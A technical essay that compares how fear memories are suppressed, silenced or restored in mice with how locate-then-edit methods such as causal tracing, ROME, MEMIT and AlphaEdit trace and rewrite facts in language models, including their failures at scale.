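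*The neurons that rewrite traumatic memories*, the Swiss research centre NCCR-Synapsy's account of the work, reports that the less afraid the mice became, the more of the recall neurons were active again. Making these neurons less excitable during extinction left the mice more afraid than controls, while doing the same to other dentate neurons had no effect. Making the recall neurons more excitable improved extinction.

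If extinction only suppressed the old memory, quieting that memory's neurons should have helped. The researchers think the memory has to be active for the mouse to rewrite it. A simpler possible explanation is that a mouse with a weakened memory of the chamber may not connect its present safety with what happened there, and so has less to learn from the visit. The experiment shows that extinction uses the original neurons, but not that their stored information has changed.

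Khalaf and Gräff (2019), in *Reactivation of Recall-Induced Neurons in the Infralimbic Cortex and the Basolateral Amygdala*, looked for the same pattern in other brain areas. They used two genes whose products appear in different parts of a neuron at different times after activity. One marked neurons active at recall three weeks after training, and the other marked those active at the end of extinction. In the basolateral amygdala and the infralimbic cortex, the two groups overlapped more than in control mice, but in the three other areas examined they did not. But the control mice stayed in their home cages and underwent neither recall nor extinction. Any mouse that visited the same chamber twice might reactivate some of the same neurons, so this comparison doesn't show that the overlap is related to the loss of fear. Khalaf and Gräff think a mixture of rewriting and suppression is likely,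 because only a low percentage of cells were reactivated.

The two laboratories may also have studied different processes. Lacagnina and colleagues marked neurons during the original training, while Khalaf's group marked them at recall a month later and began extinction soon after a recall session. These details matter because *Chronic activation of a negative engram induces behavioral and cellular abnormalities* describes the opposite outcome from repeatedly stimulating fear neurons. In that experiment, researchers marked the neurons during training and stimulated them in the home cage over a longer period. This had lasting, harmful effects on the mice, so reactivating a bad memory is evidently not enough to weaken it.

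### Amnesia and silent engrams

Extinction relies on new learning, whereas a drug can interfere with consolidation, the process by which the brain stabilizes a new memory. Blocking the production of new proteins shortly after training causes amnesia, and the usual explanation was that the memory had never consolidated.

Researchers tested this explanation in 2015. They marked dentate neurons while mice learned to fear a chamber, then immediately injected some mice with anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, and the others with saline. The next day, the anisomycin group froze much less in the chamber than the saline group. The day after that, the researchers put all the mice in a different chamber and shone light on the marked neurons, and both groups froze about the same amount. A day later, without light, the anisomycin group was still amnesic in the original chamber.

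Mice that had never received a shock did not freeze in response to the light, so the drug and the stimulation alone can't have produced the fear. The experiment also worked with a second protein blocker, and with neurons in CA1 and the amygdala. In the amygdala version, nine mice in each group learned to fear a tone. Besides freezing, the amnesic mice avoided a part of an enclosure where the light came on.

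The researchers found a likely reason the chamber itself no longer brought back the fear. In the saline group, the marked dentate neurons received stronger signals than their neighbours and had more dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where neurons receive many of their connections. Anisomycin removed both differences. But the marked neurons were still more likely to connect to marked neurons in the next region, CA3, than to unmarked ones. The researchers proposed that this pattern of connections stores the memory, while the extra synaptic strength helps natural cues activate it.

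Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017) use the term "silent engram" for a memory that only direct stimulation brings back. They found that increasing the number of spines on the engram's cells made it active again. *Optogenetics*, a review of Alzheimer's research, describes a similar repair in mice with early symptoms of the disease. Light brought back a memory the mice seemed to have lost, and strengthening the connections into the dentate gyrus then restored spine density and long-term memory.

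These experiments don't prove that the whole memory survives. The amnesia in the 2015 experiment was incomplete, since the original chamber still reactivated more marked neurons in CA3 and the amygdala than expected by chance. Light may have strengthened a weakened memory instead of restoring access to an intact one. The difference matters for theories of how memories are stored, but much less for anyone trying to erase a memory, because a weakened memory can also return.

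Ordinary forgetting can also make a memory seem erased when it isn't. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers marked neurons in 17-day-old mice, which normally form few lasting memories. At 63 days, shining light on those neurons made mice that had received early shocks freeze. Controls with a similar number of marked neurons but no early shocks did not freeze. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* (2024) found that two weeks after learning to recognize an object, mice had forgotten it and had reduced spine density in the relevant dentate neurons.

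Before researchers could stimulate chosen neurons, they would have counted all these memories as lost. Calling a memory "erased" therefore means that it did not return in the tests researchers tried.

### How other regions compensate

Removing part of a brain can also make that part seem less important than it was. If a memory survives, another region may have taken over the missing part's function.

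The hippocampus is the best-studied case. According to *Network supporting contextual fear learning after dorsal hippocampal damage has increased dependence on retrosplenial cortex*, damaging it after an animal has learned to expect shocks in a place causes severe amnesia for that place, but often doesn't stop the animal from learning to fear a new one. *Neuronal Ensembles Organize Activity to Generate Contextual Memory* reports that learning without the hippocampus is less efficient, and that rodents need more shocks or training sessions. Moriel Zelikowsky and others showed in 2013 that the prefrontal cortex can support this learning, and the first paper's title indicates that the retrosplenial cortex also becomes more important.

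Compensation can also happen within minutes. *Catching the engram* recounts a 2011 study in which Inbal Goshen and others used light-sensitive proteins to silence neurons almost instantly in CA1, a part of the hippocampus. Mice could not recall a weeks-old fear when CA1 was silenced only during the test, but they recalled it normally when the silencing began half an hour before. Apparently the brain usually uses CA1 to retrieve an old memory, but can retrieve it another way if it has time. Slower methods, such as damage or drugs, had little effect on memories this old, so researchers had long believed that fear memories stop depending on the hippocampus after a few weeks.

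A slow-acting drug might therefore miss a contribution that a flash of light would reveal. *Tracking the Time-Dependent Role of the Hippocampus in Memory Recall Using DREADDs* used a drug that silences neurons carrying an engineered receptor. The drug blocked recall one or two days after training, disrupted it in only some mice at four weeks, and had no effect at seven weeks. The memory may gradually stop depending on the hippocampus, but Goshen's result suggests that the mice might just have had another good way to recall the older memory. *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory*, a review from April 2026, describes conflicting evidence. In some experiments, rats kept the memory when they lost the hippocampus more than a week after training, but in others, silencing CA1 impaired memories more than six months old.

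How much a memory depends on a particular brain region can change. In *Hippocampal neurogenesis enhancers promote forgetting of remote fear memory after hippocampal reactivation*, mice spent ten minutes in the training chamber four weeks after they had learned to fear it. Shutting down the hippocampus with lidocaine the next day impaired their recall, but they remembered normally a day later, once the drug had worn off. A researcher who ran only the first test could have mistaken the temporary amnesia for erasure.

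The timing of the test also matters. *A Critical Time Window of Neocortex Modulation for Remote Fear Memory*, published in September 2026, examined neurons in the rat prelimbic cortex that were active 18 hours after training. On day 14, silencing them reduced freezing and stimulating them increased it. Neither effect appeared on day 2. Someone who tested these neurons only in the first few days would conclude that they played no part in the memory.

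### Disrupting a memory after recall

For a long time, the most promising way to erase an established memory was to disrupt reconsolidation. Recalling a memory seems to make it temporarily unstable, and reconsolidation is the process by which the brain stabilizes it again. In 2000, Karim Nader and others injected anisomycin into the amygdala of rats just after the rats had heard a tone they feared. The rats later froze much less at the tone. The drug had no such effect without the reminder, which suggested that recall had made the memory unstable.

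But this amnesia, like amnesia caused straight after learning, can be reversed. The researchers who revealed silent engrams in 2015 also reminded mice of a chamber a couple of days after training, then gave 11 of them anisomycin and 11 saline. The next day, the anisomycin group froze less in the chamber. A day after that, shining light on the marked dentate neurons brought the fear back. At least in this case, the drug had blocked access to the memory without destroying it.

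A drug-free version attracted even more interest because therapists could use it. In 2009 Marie Monfils and others reminded rats once of a learned fear, waited, and then began extinction while the memory was supposed to be unstable. The rats did not relapse in the usual tests, and Daniela Schiller and others reported a similar effect in people the next year. Extinction is normally thought to add a competing memory, but this procedure seemed to change the original one.

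Later attempts to reproduce the effect have been discouraging. In 2017, Laura Luyten and Tom Beckers reported that they did not find the benefit in a preregistered direct replication in rats. A registered replication in people by Anastasia Chalkia and others, published in 2020, found no lasting reduction in fear either. In 2021, Luyten, Beckers and others reported that several drugs given after recall, including protein-synthesis blockers, caused no amnesia for a feared tone in rats.

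Supporters of reconsolidation can reply that a reminder doesn't always destabilize a memory, because it may be too short or too similar to the original training to prompt an update. This is plausible, and the positive animal experiments are too numerous to dismiss. But researchers usually infer instability from the amnesia that follows. Without an independent sign of instability, they can explain any failure by saying that the memory stayed stable. Blocking reconsolidation is therefore a poor basis for promising permanent removal, because nobody can confirm in advance that the memory will destabilize.

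### Weakening and restoring synapses

In 2014, Sadegh Nabavi and others tested more directly whether changing the strength of particular synapses in rats would switch a memory off and on. They used light, rather than a tone, to activate nerve fibres that carry sound signals to the amygdala, and paired this stimulation with a shock. The rats learned to fear the stimulation.

The researchers then stimulated the same fibres slowly and repeatedly, which weakens synapses (long-term depression), and the fear disappeared. Rapid bursts, which strengthen synapses (long-term potentiation), brought it back without another shock. The researchers could remove and restore the fear repeatedly. Rapid bursts did not produce the fear in rats that had received the stimulation and the shocks separately, so in the trained rats they must have restored something left over from learning.

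It is not certain where this leftover information was stored. The slow stimulation may have weakened all the synapses but preserved their relative strengths. Or learning may have changed other parts of the circuit that the stimulation did not reach. The silent-engram researchers favoured a third possibility, that the memory lies in which neurons connect rather than in how strongly they connect. Under all three explanations, a precise change at a site the memory depends on could remove the behaviour completely and still be reversible.

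### How fast an animal relearns

Researchers can also look for a hidden memory by training the animal again, much as they retrain an edited language model in a relearning test. If the animal learns faster than one that was never trained, it has probably kept some of the memory. Researchers don't need to know where the memory is stored to use this test, which is a large advantage over stimulating neurons.

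Relearning results are harder to interpret after extinction. *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* notes that earlier studies had found both fast and slow relearning. The experimenters therefore compared rats that had been through 2 or 12 extinction sessions with rats that had never seen the chamber. They gave every rat one weak training session and tested it one and four days later. The comparison with untrained rats is essential because relearning can only be judged fast or slow relative to first-time learning.

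Fast relearning is good evidence that some of the memory survived. Slow relearning is only weak evidence that the memory was erased, because an animal that has gone through extinction may still have the old fear but has also learned that the chamber is safe, which interferes with the new training.

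## How a fact is traced to a layer and rewritten there

Locate-then-edit methods start from what happens when a language model recalls a fact. Researchers usually have no record of the model learning that fact, whereas neuroscientists can mark the neurons that are active while a mouse learns. The approach took its standard form in 2022 with Meng and colleagues' work on causal tracing and ROME.

### Causal tracing

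Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on the same prompt. Hase and colleagues give the example of "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. *Clean run.* The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its internal states. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. *Corrupted run.* The researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
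3. *Restoration run.* They keep the noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the later layers run as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state carried information that helps to produce the answer.

The researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer. The tracing effect of a state is the probability it brings back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, state restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

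To compare facts, Hase and colleagues divide this increase by the total drop in probability between the clean and corrupted runs. In the example the drop is 0.922, so a state that raised the probability to 0.462 would have a fractional effect of 0.5.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The right answer had an average probability of 27% in the clean run and about 8.5% with noise. Restoring a late state at the last token of the prompt raised the probability a lot, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there. They also found a second site that they had not expected, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

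A state in the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, so this result doesn't show which layers supplied the useful part. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention separately. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. In a further test, they restored a state but kept the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers mostly kept theirs. The MLP layers in between seem to turn the subject's name into information about the subject.

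These results locate a fact less precisely than they may appear to. Restoring the output of one MLP layer generally had almost no effect, so the MLP and attention figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. Individual cases also differed from the averages. When GPT-2 XL named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word, "Player". When the model was unsure of an answer, sometimes no site inside the subject stood out.

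The amount of noise matters too. Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the normal variation between token vectors. With a third of that, the corrupted run differed so little from the clean one that they could hardly measure the effect of restoring any state.

### Deriving the ROME edit

ROME edits $W$, the second matrix of one MLP layer, which turns a key $k$ (a pattern of activity inside the layer) into a value $v = Wk$. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key $k_*$ that represents the Space Needle. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that each end with "Space Needle" and averages the keys at the last token.

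Next, before changing any weights, it searches for a value vector, $v_*$, that makes "Paris" a likely completion when substituted for the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues a phrase such as "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

The last step finds a new matrix, $\hat W$, that returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the existing memories as little as possible. If $K$ holds the existing keys and $V$ their values, the problem is

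$$\min_{\hat W} \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The derivation assumes that training has made $W$ the best fit to the old pairs, so $WC = VK^\top$, where $C = KK^\top$. Up to a scale factor that cancels out, $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, which describes the directions they commonly point in. Nobody can list every key a model uses, so ROME estimates $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

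A vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, enforces the exact constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat W C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting $WC = VK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$, which is symmetric, gives the edit:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Finally, the requirement that $\hat W k_* = v_*$ determines $\Lambda$:

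$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator is the gap between the desired value and the current one. The whole change is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. The column $\Lambda$ determines what the edit adds to the output, while the row $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ determines how strongly the edit responds to each key, including the keys of other subjects.

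### What the edit does to other keys

A two-dimensional example makes the side effects visible. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself. The edit should make $k_* = (1, 0)$ return $v_* = (0, 1)$. The denominator is 1, so $\Lambda = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$, and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

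| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), overlapping with it | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit has no effect on the key at right angles to the edited one, but the overlapping key receives 0.6 of the change. In a real model, an edit is most likely to unintentionally affect subjects whose keys resemble the edited one.

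The covariance matrix can reduce this damage for common keys. Suppose the two components of the existing keys tend to be large together, so that $C$ has 2s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere. The key (0.6, 0.8) is now typical, and it receives only 0.2 of the change. But the value for (0, 1), which was unaffected before, now moves by half the change in the opposite direction. In two dimensions, no edit can leave the values for both keys unchanged. An MLP layer has thousands of dimensions, which makes such conflicts easier to avoid, but it also holds many more keys.

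Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each pair a true fact with a false replacement. They made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96% of paraphrases. The model still preferred the right answer for 75% of neighbouring subjects, compared with 78% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the new facts just as reliably but reduced this share to 40%.

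The edited model's text was also fairly consistent. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. But 15 human evaluators found the model's text somewhat less fluent after ROME than after a more constrained form of fine-tuning.

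On average, edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the last subject token, near the site causal tracing had found. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of where facts are stored. Hase and colleagues later showed, however, that tracing a particular fact hardly predicts where an edit to it will work.

### Editing thousands of facts at once

ROME was a tool for studying how models store facts, and it edits one fact at a time. Later in 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together.

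The first is that MEMIT treats new facts as goals to approximate. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as replacing ROME's equality constraint with a least-squares objective, which counts errors on new and old facts together. For a batch of new keys $K_1$, the change to one matrix is

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Here $R$ holds the gaps between the desired values and the current ones. $C_0$ is the average covariance of the existing keys multiplied by a constant that sets the weight of old facts relative to new ones. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, the edited key returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway between its old value and the desired one. A larger $C_0$ would protect old facts better but move the edited fact less.

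MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, the range that causal tracing implicates:

1. For each new fact, it finds a vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the state after layer 8 at the last subject token. The difference between this vector and the current state is what the edits have to supply.
2. It edits layer 3 to supply about a sixth of the difference.
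3. It runs the model again, because the change to layer 3 alters what later layers receive. It then edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining difference, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest.

Spreading an edit across several layers changes each one less than editing a single layer would. Meng and colleagues used this method to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J, which then correctly answered 97% of the edited questions and 90% of their paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, the model correctly answered 21% of the edited questions and 0.9% of the unrelated ones.

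The comparison favours MEMIT partly because it received all 10,000 facts at once. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested the harder case on GPT-J by giving MEMIT one fact at a time. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did, but MEMIT's damage to neighbouring facts still grew steadily.

### Keeping edits away from other knowledge

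Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this damage by restricting the directions in which an edit can act. They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and look for directions that these keys barely use. More precisely, they compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, keep those with eigenvalues below 0.01 as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and form the projection

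$$P = \hat U \hat U^\top$$

Multiplying any proposed change $\Delta$ by $P$ removes the part that would respond to the preserved keys. Since $\Delta P K_0$ is approximately zero, $(W + \Delta P)K_0$ is approximately equal to $WK_0$, and the matrix returns nearly the same values for those keys as before. AlphaEdit then solves for the best edit of this restricted kind:

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

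The matrix $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, and the term containing it makes a new edit less likely to overwrite those edits. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the only key this method has to preserve is (0.6, 0.8). The edit can respond only to the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6). If we ignore the penalty on large changes, the edit can still make (1, 0) return (0, 1), and (0.6, 0.8) keeps its value exactly. But (0, 1), which was not on the list of keys to preserve, now returns (0.75, 0.25). If (0, 1) were also on the list, the preserved keys would span the plane and leave no direction for any edit.

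The guarantee covers the sampled keys and combinations of them, and every preserved direction leaves less space for new facts. It applies to one matrix and doesn't ensure that the model produces the same text, because edits to earlier layers can change the keys that a later layer receives.

In the original experiments on Llama 3 8B, after 2,000 CounterFact edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99% of cases with AlphaEdit, against 66% and 64% with its predecessors MEMIT and ROME. Even with AlphaEdit, the share of neighbouring facts that survived fell from 89% to 68%, so the projection evidently did not protect everything near an edit.

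### How the methods hold up on current models

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated these experiments and got very similar results at 2,000 edits. They then continued to 10,000 edits, in batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of edits for which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
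|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

A model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50%, so the results at 5,000 edits are what a badly damaged model would produce. GPT-J's recovery is strange, because 5,000 further edits should not repair a model. A fault in the evaluation seems more likely than a real recovery, but Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open.

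After 2,000 edits, the models in this reproduction often wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the problem to the code that generates text, but the output remained poor when they replaced that code. A model that has become hard to use can therefore still get an excellent score on a test that only compares the probabilities of two answers.

The number of edits also affected behaviour unrelated to the edited facts. Suresh and Hariharan tested Llama 3 8B on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. The model's score held until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. This is a concern for anyone who wants to make a model safer by editing it, because removing a whole field of hazardous knowledge could take a great many edits.

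Stricter tests reveal problems after fewer edits. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B and measured how accurately it produced the new answer, rather than whether it preferred that answer to the old one. AlphaEdit scored 80% and ROME 15%. The model's average score on five general tests fell from 62 to 25 with AlphaEdit and to 18 with ROME. On Qwen2.5 7B, both methods scored zero for the edited facts.

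Results also differ greatly between models. Li, Xu and Xu (2026) report in *ALOE* that 839 CounterFact edits with ROME or MEMIT left almost none of the new facts in place on two Llama models. On Qwen3 8B, ROME inserted 98% of them and MEMIT 86%, but ROME left at most 20% of answers to unrelated prompts unchanged. AlphaEdit inserted 98% of the facts into Llama 3.1 8B, but only about a third of answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same.

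Li and colleagues explain such failures as a problem of addressing. An edit has to specify both what to add and which internal states should receive it (the address). In ROME, the row vector $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ sets the address, but nothing in its derivation makes it distinguish a paraphrase from a question about a neighbouring subject. Li and colleagues' own method trains the address separately. With this narrower address, the method preserved at least 98% of unrelated answers but produced the new facts for fewer than half of the paraphrases.

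The edit is designed for models in which each MLP layer adds its output directly to the residual stream, but Gemma 2 rescales that output first. Suresh and Hariharan think this is why AlphaEdit reached only 45% on Gemma 2. They also report a failure on Phi-3, but the test may not have worked properly for that model, since it scored 46% before editing and the other models in the study scored between 8% and 22%.

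### Why edits accumulate damage

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) offers an explanation for the gap between making edits in one large batch and making them in a long series. Liu, Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits one by one to several models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Methods that don't account for earlier edits, such as the standard form of MEMIT, typically broke down within a few hundred edits. AlphaEdit lasted longer but also failed on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000.

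Their analysis concerns the size of the weights. If a method ignores earlier edits, its thousandth update can be as large as its first, so in the worst case the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits. When a method takes earlier keys into account, as AlphaEdit does, it divides each update by a sum that grows with every edit. The limit on the size of the update numbered $t$ then shrinks roughly as $1/t$. Adding these limits gives logarithmic growth, because

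$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{t} \le 1 + \log t$$

After 10,000 edits this sum is just under 10, whereas the sum of 10,000 equal updates is 10,000. These upper limits assume that the gap each edit has to close stays bounded, which can fail once a model starts to break down. In the experiments, a version of MEMIT that accounted for earlier edits worked until about 6,000 edits. The weights then grew dramatically, and both the edits and the model's general ability deteriorated.

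Liu and colleagues also derived a way to make edits one at a time that produces the same weights as a single batch. The method keeps a running total of the keys and measures each new gap against the original weights, so errors from earlier updates do not affect later ones. The total change has a fixed limit, however many edits follow. The equivalence is exact for one layer, or for several layers edited independently, but not for the usual form of MEMIT, in which each layer's update depends on changes to the layers before it.

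With this method, Qwen3 8B still produced 91% of the new answers after 10,000 CounterFact edits. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 72.5 after the first 1,000 edits and 70.5 after all 10,000. This is strong evidence that a long series of edits doesn't have to destroy a model. But keeping the weights stable apparently doesn't make an edit apply to the right questions. Only 49% of the edits carried over to paraphrases, and the score for preserving unrelated answers was 11% after 1,000 edits and 9% after 10,000.

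### Do single neurons hold facts?

All of these methods edit whole matrices. A stronger claim is that a fact is stored in a few individual neurons in the MLP layers. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, trace this claim to a 2022 paper by Damai Dai and others, who coined the term "knowledge neuron" and argued that two to five neurons could account for a relational fact.

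The search for these neurons uses gradients instead of restored states. The researchers raise a neuron's activity gradually from zero to its normal level, $\bar w$, and add up how strongly the probability of the right answer, $P$, responds along the way:

$$\text{attribution} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\gamma$$

Dai's group then kept the neurons that scored highly for many phrasings of the fact. When they set these neurons to zero, the right answer became less probable and other words were largely unaffected.

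This shows that the neurons influence the answer, but they seem to be poor places to edit. In Meng and colleagues' CounterFact tests, a knowledge-neuron method made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer in only 29% of cases, little better than the 22% they measured with no edit. Their maps of a closely related gradient measure were also scattered and did not show the middle-layer site they had found with causal tracing.

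By itself, finding only a few neurons is weak evidence that the model stores a fact compactly. In the version of the search that Niu and colleagues ran, the experimenter adjusts a threshold until two to five neurons remain, so the search would return a few neurons for almost anything, however the model stored it.

Niu and colleagues tested this by applying the search to grammar. They used BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, and gave it sentences that needed "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. They found one neuron associated with the singular words and another with the plural. Switching these neurons off shifted the probabilities in the expected direction but seldom changed which word the model chose. They got the same result with facts. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", regularities in which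 words follow which, rather than knowledge.

The grammar result shows that finding a few influential neurons is not enough to identify a fact. It doesn't rule out that neurons hold facts, since a model could store grammar and facts in the same way. Niu and colleagues get stronger evidence by checking what else changes after an edit. If an edit makes the model name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital. If an edit changes the answer to a question about treating a toothache, it should also change the answer when the question says "tooth pain." The editing method ROME did poorly on both kinds of test.

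Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged the first problem. In their account, a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with Seattle as the subject, so changing both takes two edits. This follows from the derivation, because ROME writes its change under the key for one subject, and a prompt that never mentions that subject doesn't produce that key.

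Chen and colleagues object to knowledge neurons for a related reason. They find that different phrasings of a question about the same fact can lead to different neurons, so a developer who edited the neurons for one phrasing could miss those for another.

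## Whether the traced location predicts a successful edit

Meng and colleagues found that the traced site matched the best layers to edit, but they compared averages, which can match even when the results for individual facts do not. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact that traces strongly to layer 6 should be easier to change at layer 6 than a fact that traces mainly to layer 17. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction one fact at a time.

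### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

The study took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was knowledge in the model to find. The depth at which tracing effects peaked varied widely between facts. Many peaked outside the six layers that MEMIT edits (layers 4 to 9, counting from 1), for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

For each fact, the researchers then measured the tracing effect at nine layers spread through the model and the rewrite score of a ROME edit made at each of those layers. The tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers.

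At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13. Facts with strong tracing effects there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. This correlation accounts for less than 2% of the variation in edit scores, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also pooled the layers and used regression to predict the rewrite score. They judged each regression by its $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that it accounts for:

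$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is an actual score, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted score and $\bar y$ is the average actual score. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression does no better than always guessing that average.

| Information used to predict the score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Which layer the edit changed | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
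| Both | 0.948 |

Once the regression included the layer, adding the tracing effect explained only another 0.1% of the variation.

The figure of 0.947 is less impressive than it looks, because most of what the layer explains is probably the difference between the last layer and all the others. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. ROME is at a disadvantage there because it changes the vector at the subject's last token, and after the last layer no attention remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt. When nearly all edits succeed, it is also hard for tracing or any other measure to predict which ones will.

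Tracing also adds very little on measurements where the choice of layer explains less of the variation. On paraphrased prompts, the layer accounted for only 28% of the variation in ROME's scores, and tracing accounted for another 2.4 percentage points. When the researchers fine-tuned a single layer instead of using ROME, the layer accounted for 76% of the variation in rewrite scores, and tracing added 0.2 percentage points.

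Another possible explanation is that facts are so spread out that an edit to any layer hits part of the fact. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 74 facts with concentrated tracing effects, meaning that no more than three other layers had even half the effect of the strongest layer. The edit layer alone predicted edit success with an $R^2$ of 0.927, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.929. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second set of questions, and a different way of locating facts, which sets MLP outputs to zero in a normal run instead of restoring them in a corrupted one.

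### Erasing and strengthening facts

Tracing measures what restores a true answer, whereas the standard edit inserts a false one. Tracing might be a better guide to edits that resemble it more closely, so Hase and colleagues devised four other tasks and tried each with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. The last column shows the largest amount of variation, among the four methods, that tracing explained beyond what the layer alone explained.

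| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the standard task) | Make a false answer likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer even more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Produce the true answer although noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

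Of the editing tasks, Fact Forcing most closely resembles tracing, because it uses the same noisy input and has the same goal. The gain of 3.2 points was about 9% of the variation that the layer had left unexplained, so tracing results contain some information about where this kind of edit works. But the task has little practical use, and even here Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

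The Fact Erasure result is the most relevant to safety. It covers 489 facts whose true answers had a probability of at least 2% before editing. An edit counts as successful if it makes the true answer less likely, so it can succeed by suppressing the answer without removing the fact. The experiment shows that tracing is a poor guide to where suppression works, but it doesn't test whether tracing can show where to remove a fact permanently.

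Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where a model's activations carry information about the answer, but they treat which weights to change as a different question. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

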